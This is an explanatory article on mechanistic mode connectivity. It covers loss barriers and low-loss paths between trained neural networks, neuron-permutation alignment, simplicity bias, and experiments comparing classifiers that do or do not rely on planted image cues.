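# Mechanistic mode connectivity: loss barriers between neural networks that use different mechanisms

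## What are loss barriers and connecting paths between trained networks?

Mechanistic mode connectivity concerns neural networks that fit the same data equally well but rely on different properties of the input. For example, one image classifier may recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass they usually stand on. The central question is whether gradual changes to the weights can turn one such network into the other while its performance stays good throughout. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) named the topic and defined its terms in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Their work combines earlier research on the geometry of the loss that training minimizes and on which features networks learn when several would work.

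### Barriers on a straight line

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and numbers called weights determine its output. A small image classifier can have a million weights, and if each weight is a coordinate, the network is a point in a million-dimensional space. The loss, written L, measures how badly a network with given weights fits a dataset. Training lowers the loss step by step, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the downhill direction at each step from a small random batch of examples. A minimizer is a setting of the weights, found by training, at which the loss is close to zero. Much of the literature calls a minimizer a "mode", which is where the term "mode connectivity" comes from.

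Two training runs normally end at different minimizers, A and B, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If the networks have the same architecture, the straight line between A and B consists of the points (1−t)A + tB for t from 0 to 1. Every point on the line is a complete network. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B, and the resulting network may not work.

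The loss barrier measures how badly it can fail. In the form that Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, gave it, the barrier is

B(A, B) = max over t of { L((1−t)A + tB) − [(1−t)L(A) + tL(B)] }.

The square bracket holds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Suppose that A has a loss of 0.02 and B a loss of 0.06, and that someone evaluates three networks between them:

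| t | Loss on the line | Weighted average of the end losses | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The estimated barrier is 1.20, the largest excess among the five points. Some papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead of the weighted one. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. But if the loss climbs evenly from 0.1 at A to 0.5 at B, the plain average gives a barrier of 0.2 even though the line has no hump, while the weighted average gives zero. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is approximately zero.

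Independently trained networks usually have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured the test error along the line between two independently trained VGG-16 networks, which are convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The error reached 90% halfway along the line, the same as random guessing. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers shrink in very wide networks of one or two layers and grow quickly as layers are added.

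### Curved paths

A barrier on the straight line leaves open whether some other route avoids it. In 2018 two groups independently reported that one does. Garipov and colleagues used very simple curves. Their quadratic path is

(1−t)²A + 2t(1−t)C + t²B,

where C is a third set of weights that controls how the curve bends. To find C, they drew a random t, computed the loss of the network at that point on the curve, adjusted C to lower it, and repeated. They also tried two straight segments that meet at C. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, both kinds of path kept training loss and test error nearly constant for a 164-layer residual network (ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers). Since the search for C runs on some dataset, a quadratic path depends on that dataset in a way that a straight line does not.

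Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to look for a low-loss path between A and B. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two, adjusted each one to lower its loss while moving only at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss along the chain still rose. For several ResNets and DenseNets (a related design), the training loss along the chain stayed close to its value at the ends, and the test error rose slightly. The networks at the two ends made different errors, with at most 70% of the images that one misclassified also misclassified by the other. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the low-loss weights form a single connected region.

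### Straight lines after shared pretraining

Developers often start with a network pretrained on a large general dataset, rather than with random weights, and fine-tune it by training it further on the task at hand. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of networks from one checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The new tasks included chest X-rays and drawings. They found no barrier on the straight line between two fine-tuned networks.

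Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had barriers between them, even when both runs began from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to prevent a barrier, and the pretraining seems to matter. The fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together (a distance of 193 versus 815 on the task with real photographs) and had far more similar internal features. Neyshabur and colleagues described them as sitting in one basin, roughly a convex region of low loss surrounded by higher loss.

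### Reordering neurons

Some barriers have nothing to do with what the networks compute. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = ½[relu(w₁·x) + relu(w₂·x)],

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights (2, −2), the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, and the output is |x|. With weights (−2, 2) the neurons have traded jobs and the output is again |x|. The midpoint of the line between them is (0, 0), and that network outputs 0 for every input. If the data consist of x = −1 and x = 1 with |x| as the correct answer, and the loss is the mean squared error, then the loss is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 in the middle. Two identical functions have a barrier of 1 between them. Swap the two neurons of the second network and its weights become (2, −2). The line shrinks to a point and the barrier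 is gone.

The example also helps explain why curved paths exist. With two neurons, only these two settings compute |x|, so every path between them must pass through points with nonzero loss. With an idle third neuron added, the endpoints become (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0), and the output is correct whenever the positive weights sum to 2 and the negative ones to −2. The loss therefore stays at zero if we gradually move the 2 from neuron 1 to neuron 3, then the −2 from neuron 2 to neuron 1, then the 2 from neuron 3 to neuron 2. The straight line still runs through (0, 0, 0). Entezari and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Şimşek and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join isolated, reordered copies of a minimizer into one connected set.

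In a larger network, reordering means applying a permutation matrix P to a layer's weights and biases (W becomes PW, b becomes Pb) and undoing it in the next layer, whose weights V become VPᵀ. The network's function does not change. The 50-layer ResNet has about 10 to the power 55,109 such reorderings. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by SGD in sufficiently wide networks would have no barrier on the straight line between them after a suitable reordering of their neurons. They proved this only for a wide, untrained network with one hidden layer. Their evidence, from more than 3,000 trained networks, was largely indirect. Barriers between independently trained networks behaved much like barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network.

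Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave direct evidence that reordering a network's neurons can reduce or remove loss barriers. One of their methods, activation matching, runs the same data through both networks and pairs neurons that respond alike. Another, weight matching, compares only the weights and takes seconds. After weight matching, the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 fell to zero when the networks were several times wider than standard, but a barrier remained at standard width. On ImageNet the barrier dropped by 67%. As Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge, a search can prove that a reordering that removes the barrier exists, but a failed search can't prove that none does, because there are too many reorderings to try them all.

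### Where these findings stand

The 2018 results on curved paths now look weaker, although the idea behind them looks stronger. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that the training script Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed by default. Two networks trained that way started from identical weights and ended up close together. When Tian and colleagues applied the curve-finding method to a pair with different seeds, the training loss along the path rose above 1.15. Garipov and colleagues wrote that their networks had different random initializations, and the default doesn't show which seeds they used, so this part of the criticism is an inference. The failed rerun seems more serious, though it involved only one pair. Four reruns of Draxler and colleagues' method gave peak losses between 0.5 and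 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one.

Tian and colleagues then proposed a replacement procedure, which moves a few layers slightly toward the destination network, rescales the weights, retrains briefly and repeats these steps thousands of times. It connected independently trained classifiers of about ten architectures, including a small transformer. With extra tuning, it kept the training loss below 0.006 along a path between two 18-layer ResNets. Such a path can take most of a day to compute on a modern graphics processor, and it does not resemble a curve with one bend. There is now better evidence than in 2018 that low-loss paths exist between independent image classifiers, but it is less clear whether those paths are simple. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended the procedure to an image generator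 and to a model that matches pictures with captions.

Straight low-loss paths remain the exception. Yao and colleagues note that they typically require either shared early training or neuron alignment, and Ainsworth and colleagues had already cited work in which even fine-tuned networks had barriers between them. Theory has partly confirmed the role of alignment. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in networks without nonlinearities, the zero-loss weights can fall into disconnected pieces, and that permuting neurons is enough to bring any two solutions into the same piece, though the path between them may be curved.

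The evidence for the full conjecture is weaker. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, still found a notable barrier between convolutional networks after reordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns networks two at a time, with a new reordering for each pair, and that it would be more useful to claim that one reordering per network makes it compatible with all the others. When comparing mechanisms, it seems safest to treat alignment as a necessary precaution, because a barrier between two unaligned networks may mean no more than the one in the |x| example.

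### Cues and simplicity bias

None of this research examined how the networks at the two ends solved their task. Most image collections allow more than one solution. Lubana and colleagues give the example of backgrounds, which correlate with object categories because of how people collect photographs. A classifier can therefore find the right label from the object's shape or from its background. Both methods give a low loss on the original data, but only the one that uses shape is likely to keep working when the object appears somewhere unusual. The background here is a cue, also called a spurious attribute, which is an easily detected feature that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.

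Ordinary training tends to favour simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using datasets they built for the purpose. They called one feature simpler than another if it can separate the classes using a boundary with fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, each image stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, which showed that the networks had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle.

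On related synthetic data, the bias persisted even when the simple feature predicted the label less well than the complex ones, and neither adversarial training nor averaging the predictions of several networks eliminated it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. It is harder to say how extreme the bias is on natural photographs, because nobody controls which features are available. Shah and colleagues offered the wider claim only as a conjecture.

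If simplicity bias causes networks trained on a given dataset to rely on the same easy features, then the pairs that researchers connected between 2018 and 2022 probably relied on similar features. Lubana and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it was unclear whether dissimilar networks connect at all. For example, one minimizer might identify objects by their background and another by their shape, with equally low loss on the same photographs. The question is whether a low-loss path joins the two and, if so, whether it can be straight.

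## When do two networks count as using the same mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues distinguish a network that relies on shape from one that relies on background by altering the input. Comparing weights would not work, because two copies of the same network have different weights if their neurons are in a different order. If a classifier still recognizes cows when the background changes from a meadow to a beach, it does not depend on the meadow.

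### Resetting one attribute at a time

To make this exact, Lubana and colleagues assume that hidden variables, called latents, generate every example. In a photograph, one latent might fix the object's shape, another the background and another the lighting. A generating process maps a list of latent values z = (z₁, …, zₘ) to an image x and its label y. They also assume that the latents are statistically independent and that each image comes from exactly one list, so one can in principle recover z from x.

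A unit intervention resets a single latent and leaves the others alone. To intervene on an image, one recovers z, replaces zᵢ with a new value α and generates the image again. A cow on grass becomes the same cow on sand, and the label stays the same. Doing this to every image in a dataset D produces a counterfactual dataset. A model is invariant to the intervention if resetting the latent does not raise its loss on average over the possible values of α:

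L(D) = average over α of L(D with zᵢ set to α).

Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the model with weights θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Suppose a dataset contains only images of cows on grass and ships on water, and the loss is the error rate. A shape model classifies each image using only the object's shape, and a background model uses only the background. A mixed model uses both and picks a label at random when they conflict. We randomize the background by replacing it with grass or water, chosen with equal probability for each image, and keeping the label. About half of the objects are then on the wrong background.

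| Model | Accuracy on original images | Background randomized | Shape randomized | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 50% | background |
| Background | 100% | 50% | 100% | shape |
| Mixed | 100% | 75% | 75% | neither |

The mixed model is right on the half of the images where object and surroundings agree, and it guesses correctly on half of the rest. These models cannot be told apart on the original images, but they have different sets of invariances, so the definition counts three mechanisms. No model could score 100% in both tests, because a cow on water is labeled "cow" if the background was reset and "ship" if the shape was reset.

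### Why single interventions are supposed to suffice

Ten attributes can be reset in 1,023 combinations, but a proposition by Lubana and colleagues shows that ten tests are enough. A model is invariant to two unit interventions made together if it is invariant to each of them, but not if it is invariant to only one. The proof undoes the resets one at a time. For example, if an image is given a new background and new lighting, a model that ignores lighting makes the same prediction as it would under the old lighting. If the model also ignores the background, its prediction is the same as for the original image.

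The argument fails for interventions that change several latents together. Suppose a model responds only to the object's rotation. One intervention turns the object 30 degrees clockwise and changes the background, and another turns it 30 degrees counterclockwise and changes the lighting. Either one alone can alter the prediction, but together they leave it unchanged. Resets of separate latents can't cancel like this. Independence also makes a single test easier to interpret. If the lighting always changed with the background, either could cause a higher loss.

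In the synthetic datasets that Lubana and colleagues built, the value of the planted cue depends on the label, so the cue and the object are correlated in the training images. Their tests allow this correlation because they require only that an experimenter can change the cue without changing the object.

The proof, however, assumes that each prediction stays the same even on images that another reset has already altered, while the definition concerns only the average loss after one reset of the original data. Suppose the interventions blank out an attribute, and a model uses the shape if it is present and the background otherwise. The model labels every image correctly when either one is blanked out, but it can only guess when both are. Removing a cue counts as a unit intervention in the experiments, so testing attributes one at a time could miss this kind of backup.

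### Mechanistic connectivity

Two minimizers are mechanistically connected if a single path between them has no loss barrier on the original data or on any of the counterfactual datasets. On ordinary photographs, the loss may stay flat along a path from a network that relies on the background to one that relies on shape. But somewhere along that path the networks must stop depending on the background, and testing them on photographs with random backgrounds can reveal that change.

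Two networks that use different mechanisms don't always have a loss barrier between them, even on a counterfactual dataset. Suppose one network classifies images by background and the other by shape. On images with random backgrounds, the loss could fall evenly along the path from the background network's high value to the shape network's low one, and the barrier would be zero. Lubana and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring both networks to be minimizers on every counterfactual dataset. Taken literally, though, that requirement would exclude a pair of identical shape networks, since neither has a low loss when the shape is random. It seems safer to compare the two networks' invariances first and then look for barriers.

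### What the verdict depends on

Whether two models count as similar depends on which interventions are tested. Testing more interventions can reveal a difference between models that had counted as similar, so a finding of similarity is provisional. More tests can't overturn a finding of dissimilarity, because the difference already found remains.

There is no agreed list of attributes for natural photographs, and the choice of attributes and how to test them can reverse a conclusion. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made hybrid images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and found that convolutional classifiers favoured the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead suppressed one attribute at a time. A standard 50-layer ResNet kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture. It kept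 83% when they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. By this test the network relies mainly on local shape.

Burgert and colleagues argue that the hybrids carried colour and bits of outline along with the texture. Their own interventions don't perfectly isolate one attribute either. By their measurements, the smoothing filter removes about half of the texture and about a fifth of the shape information. "Shape" also seems to be more than one attribute, given how much the grid size matters.

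Whether a network counts as invariant to a cue also depends on the baseline. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 small photographs without any cue, then tested it on photographs with a picture of a garment attached. Accuracy fell from 48.5% to 31%, whether the garment matched the photograph's class or was random. The network is therefore not invariant to the cue when the baseline is plain photographs, but it is invariant to randomizing the garments when the baseline is photographs with matching ones. It had never seen a garment in training, so it could not have learned to use one as evidence for a label. The drop probably reflects an unfamiliar input, and a loss of accuracy alone does not prove that a network relies on a cue.

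We must also choose how large a change counts, because losses in trained networks are almost never exactly equal. Lubana and colleagues describe one group of fine-tuned networks as completely invariant to a cue, though in one setting accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 74.1% depending on whether the cue was removed, kept or randomized. Suppose the mixed model in the table followed the shape in 90% of conflicts instead of guessing. It would score 95% with random backgrounds and 55% with random shapes. It would then be grouped with the original mixed model at zero tolerance, but with the shape model at a tolerance of five points.

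### Same invariances, different algorithms

All of these tests treat the network as a black box. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the study of a model through its inputs and outputs "behavioural" and the study of its internal computations "mechanistic". By these definitions, mechanistic similarity is behavioural, despite its name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns against separating the two too sharply, since a mechanistic explanation is meant to show how the behaviour arises. Still, two networks can have the same invariances but different internal computations.

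Zhong, Liu and colleagues gave a well-known example in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 positions. The networks place each number on a circle. Some then use what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, every pair that sums to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 0 and 1, has its midpoint on one line through the centre, so the line reveals the answer. The scores for a candidate answer c are

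Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both are highest at the correct c, except that the Pizza score vanishes when a and b lie opposite each other and the midpoint falls on the centre. Networks compensate by combining several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

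If the latents are a and b, resetting either one while keeping the label ruins the accuracy of both kinds of network. Neither kind has any invariances, so the two count as mechanistically similar. Zhong and colleagues needed finer measurements to tell them apart, such as how strongly the score of the correct answer varies with the distance between a and b.

Later work has questioned whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, in which each neuron responds to a regularly spaced group of numbers and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. In the same way, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13.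 *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found nearly identical internal geometry in the Clock and Pizza models. Whether the two share an algorithm seems to depend on how detailed a description of the algorithm is used.

### Comparing networks that have many valid explanations

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then working out what each component does. Comparing circuits is a problematic way to decide whether two networks use the same mechanism, because even one network can have many circuits for the same behaviour, each with many possible interpretations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons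 to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but in the experiments that varied network size, no network had exactly one explanation. If this holds more widely, comparing one circuit from each network is unreliable, because even two valid circuits from the same network can differ. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny, and note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the behaviour and helps to control it.

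In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare whole families of networks. They call an algorithmic description of a network an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour in question, so the variants should share the original's interpretation.

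Each round of their test draws two variants of each network and makes two comparisons. It checks whether the two variants of network A have internal activations closer to each other than to those of a variant of B, and then does the same with A and B exchanged. Closeness here means how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant is closer in n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

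1 − |s/n − 1|.

If two networks have the same interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If the network's own variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also seems to reflect partial similarity.

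Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task where the model must identify who receives an object in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, although two cross-family pairs scored higher for reasons that remain unclear. The permutation result is stronger evidence than this comparison. Sun and Toneva decided which language model components they could safely alter by using circuits that other researchers had already found, so the method still depended on interpretation for these models.

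In their theory, large differences in activations imply different interpretations, after allowances for differences in output and other errors, but similar activations guarantee much less if each interpretation can be implemented in very different ways. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm also depends on which translations between neurons and algorithm steps one permits, much as whether they have the same invariances depends on which interventions one lists. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, practically any network implements any algorithm if these translations are unrestricted.

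Most experiments on loss barriers and mechanisms alter images or sentences and measure how the loss changes. From here on, "mechanism" and "mechanistically similar" therefore have the behavioural meaning Lubana and colleagues gave them, which is relative to a stated set of interventions. "Same circuit" and "same algorithm" refer to the internal computation, which matters again when asking whether the absence of a barrier can show that two networks compute the same way.

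## Are image classifiers that rely on a planted cue cut off from those that do not?

To test whether a low-loss path can join networks with different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues needed pairs of networks whose mechanisms clearly differed. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs with an artificial cue added. Because of simplicity bias, the network trained on the altered photographs tends to learn the cue, which the originals don't contain.

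### Three datasets and four tests

The simplest dataset adds a three-by-three-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depends on the class. The second uses CIFAR-100, and the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number while its position gives the second. The third, Dominoes, borrows the stacked design of Shah and colleagues. It joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a greyscale image of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which also has ten classes, so each kind of object always appears with the same kind of garment.

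Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks from scratch for 100 passes through the data, varying the share of training images that carried the cue. When every image had the cue, the network's predictions did not depend on the photograph at all. When only some images have it, the network must still classify the others by their content, so it may learn to use the cue when it is present and the photograph otherwise.

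Four test sets show what a network relies on. The table gives the expected accuracy on CIFAR-10 of an ideal network that uses only the box, and the results for a ResNet-18 that Lubana and colleagues trained on 2,500 photographs without boxes.

| Test set | Change to the images | Box-only network (ideal) | Network trained without boxes (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | none, the box matches the class | 100% | 47.4% |
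| Cue absent | no box | 10% | 47.5% |
| Cue randomized | box in a random position | 10% | 47.5% |
| Image randomized | box kept, photograph swapped for a random one | 100% | 9.7% |

In the last test the correct answer is the class that the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box can only guess. The measured network's overall accuracy is low because it was trained on so few images. Its counterpart on CIFAR-100 scored between 16.4% and 16.5% on the first three tests and 1.2% on the last, where guessing gives 1%. The networks in the path experiments had far more data, but the no-cue networks showed the same pattern. Randomizing the cue did not change their performance, though it substantially lowered that of the cue networks.

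### Four paths between a cue network and a no-cue network

Lubana and colleagues then examined four paths between each cue network and a no-cue network of the same architecture:

- the straight line between them
- the straight line after permutation alignment
- a quadratic path trained on images with the cue
- a quadratic path trained on images without the cue

They did the alignment with activation matching, choosing the best match for each layer before moving to the next.

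Both straight lines had barriers, so aligning the two networks did not make them linearly mode connected. The quadratic paths, which bend once, had no barriers on the kind of data used to train the paths, so a network that relies on a planted cue is not cut off from one that ignores it. This pattern held for both architectures and all three datasets.

On the counterfactual datasets, however, performance changed along the quadratic paths, so Lubana and colleagues conclude that the networks are not mechanistically connected. This conclusion follows almost directly from the choice of endpoints. On images with a randomized photograph, a box-only network scores 100% and a no-cue network about 10%, so every continuous path between them must leave the region of low loss.

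A quadratic path trained on one dataset did not keep the loss low on the others. This makes sense given how the path is built. Halfway along, half of each weight comes from C, the set of weights that controls the bend, and a quarter comes from each endpoint. Training adjusts C only to lower the loss on the chosen images. If those images all have boxes, the networks in the middle can rely on boxes, and training does not penalize them for failing when the boxes move.

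The quadratic result is somewhat surprising because Lubana and colleagues used Garipov and colleagues' method for finding curves, which later failed in Tian and colleagues' single rerun with different random seeds. Images with a box may be easier to fit than ordinary photographs, but that doesn't explain the paths trained on images without boxes. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with endpoints that certainly started from different random weights.

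### Where along a curve the mechanism changes

An earlier experiment shows how the change happens. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used images in which several attributes predict the label equally well. Some were drawings of simple shapes that varied in colour, size and orientation, and others were photographs of faces, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity.

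Suppose that in the training images red shapes are always upright, blue ones always tilted and green ones always on their side. A network can sort them into three classes by colour or by orientation. To see which it uses, Scimeca and colleagues tested it on all combinations of the two attributes, such as red tilted shapes, and measured how often its answers matched the colour and how often they matched the orientation. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on orientation, because colour and orientation indicate the same class in a third of the combinations.

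They trained one network to rely on orientation by using all the combinations with orientation as the label, and trained another to rely on colour in the same way. They then looked for a quadratic path between the two with zero loss on the images where colour and orientation agree, and found one. No network can score 100% on both tests, so the attribute the network relies on has to switch somewhere along the path.

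Along each path, the networks generally switched quickly, and only once, from relying on one attribute to relying on the other, and most relied heavily on one attribute. Between the colour network and the orientation network, colour dominated until close to the orientation end. For the face images, ethnicity also dominated more of the path from an ethnicity network to a gender network than gender did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the colour and orientation curve to show that training loss can stay low while test loss rises sharply.

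Scimeca and colleagues took the longer colour segment as a sign that weight space contains many more colour solutions than orientation solutions. As further evidence, they found that a colour network still relied on colour after they moved its weights a long way at random and retrained it on images where either attribute worked. Orientation networks treated the same way gradually switched to colour. They also estimated how large a network must be to learn each attribute. About 1,200 weights were enough for colour, but 273,000 were too few to memorize the orientation labels.

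The length of a segment by itself seems to be weak evidence of how many solutions of each kind exist. A single curve samples very little of such a high-dimensional space. The bend was also found by gradient descent on images where either attribute was sufficient, and ordinary training on such images already favours colour. The colour segment might therefore be long more because of how the path was found than because more solutions rely on colour.

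### Why some low-loss path should exist

Lubana and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a path. In Proposition 2, they state that a continuous path without barriers joins two mechanistically dissimilar networks if both are minimizers on the same dataset and the architecture has enough spare neurons. They derive this from the result that adding one neuron per layer connects all the reordered copies of a minimizer, and they argue that the proof does not depend on the distribution of the data.

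The cited result does not seem to support this. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. They show that the set joining these reorderings contains every zero-loss network for networks with one hidden layer and a special class of activation functions, assuming that the data cover the whole input space.

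That last assumption rules out the case where a cue network and a no-cue network both have zero loss. If the data cover every possible input, zero loss means giving the right answer on every input, but the two networks disagree when the box is in the wrong place. Şimşek and colleagues themselves point to a finite dataset, constructed by Kuditipudi and colleagues in 2019, for which a network with spare neurons has isolated zero-loss solutions.

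*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), which Lubana and colleagues also cite, is a better basis for the proposition. It proves connectivity for finite datasets when the first layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers this requirement to N + 1 neurons for N examples. The other requirements are that the later layers get steadily narrower, that the loss is convex in the network's output, and that the activation function always increases and can take any value. If two such networks both have a loss of at most α, they are connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds α. The theorem doesn't restrict how the networks behave on inputs outside the training set, so it applies to networks with different mechanisms.

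The proof uses spare neurons much as the |x| example did. It runs as follows:

1. Adjust each network, without changing its loss, until its first layer responds to the N examples in N linearly independent ways.
2. Because there are N + 1 neurons, at least one neuron's responses to the examples are a weighted sum of the others' responses. Transfer its outgoing weights to those others. The output stays the same and the neuron becomes idle.
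3. Give the idle neuron the same incoming weights as some neuron k. Then move k's outgoing weights to it, so that k becomes idle instead.
4. Change k's incoming weights to those of the matching neuron in the other network. This has no effect on the output because k is idle.
5. Repeat until the two first layers are identical. An earlier theorem then supplies a path for the remaining layers.

With only N neurons, the result can fail. Nguyen considers a network with one hidden layer and as many linearly independent target outputs as hidden neurons. The neurons' responses to those examples form a square matrix, which must be invertible wherever the loss is zero. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the matrix's determinant, so any continuous path from the network to the copy with those neurons swapped must cross a point where the determinant is zero and the network no longer fits the data.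 The |x| example, which has two data points, fits this pattern.

Even this theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem would require 50,001 neurons in the first layer. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has only 64 filters, each of which uses the same weights at every position in the image. The theorem also excludes the usual ReLU activation, because it is flat for negative inputs. For these networks, the only evidence that a path exists comes from the experiments.

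The theorem also does not specify the shape of the path, so it does not imply that a quadratic path should work or that a straight line should fail. The proof changes the first layer neuron by neuron, with several moves for each, so the path can have tens of thousands of bends.

### Could the barrier have another cause?

The barriers on the straight lines are harder to interpret than the results on the quadratic paths, because independently trained networks usually have a barrier on the line between them even when they learn from the same data. Alignment is supposed to remove this barrier and leave only the part caused by different mechanisms, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that a barrier remained between two similarly trained ResNets of standard width after weight matching. So a barrier between a cue network and a no-cue network, even after alignment, is not enough to show that the cue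 caused it.

A useful control would be to train two cue networks from different random weights, align them and measure the barrier, then do the same with two no-cue networks. If the mixed pair had a much higher barrier than either control pair, the difference in mechanism would be the likely cause. Lubana and colleagues describe no such control for their ResNets and VGGs. They do report one for small networks with a single hidden layer, where only pairs with the same mechanism connected.

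The size of the barrier matters as well as its presence. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* calls two networks "essentially linearly connected" if reordering significantly lowers the barrier, even if some remains. The question under this looser standard is whether reordering lowers the barrier less for a mixed pair than for a pair with the same mechanism.

The alignment method matches neurons one layer at a time, which can miss a better overall reordering. Lubana and colleagues also aligned the networks using images without cues, which would give any neurons that detect the box little to respond to. This second problem is less serious because they saw no noticeable difference when they tried images with cues in a few experiments.

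The two networks also learned from different data, so a barrier between them could come from that difference even if their mechanisms were the same. In *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an early version of the work, Lubana et al. (2022) asked the slightly different question of whether models trained on different distributions are mode connected.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found barriers between networks even when neither network's training data had a cue that the other's lacked. They split the training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 into random halves with the same mix of classes. They then trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights, one on each half, and presented the classes in the same order. With small batches of 32 images, the deeper networks had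 barriers between them, and accuracy dropped along the straight line between their weights.

Larger batches or smaller learning rates reduced the barriers, and some pairs of ResNets became linearly mode connected. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with a formula for the amount of noise in training,

g = ε(N/B − 1),

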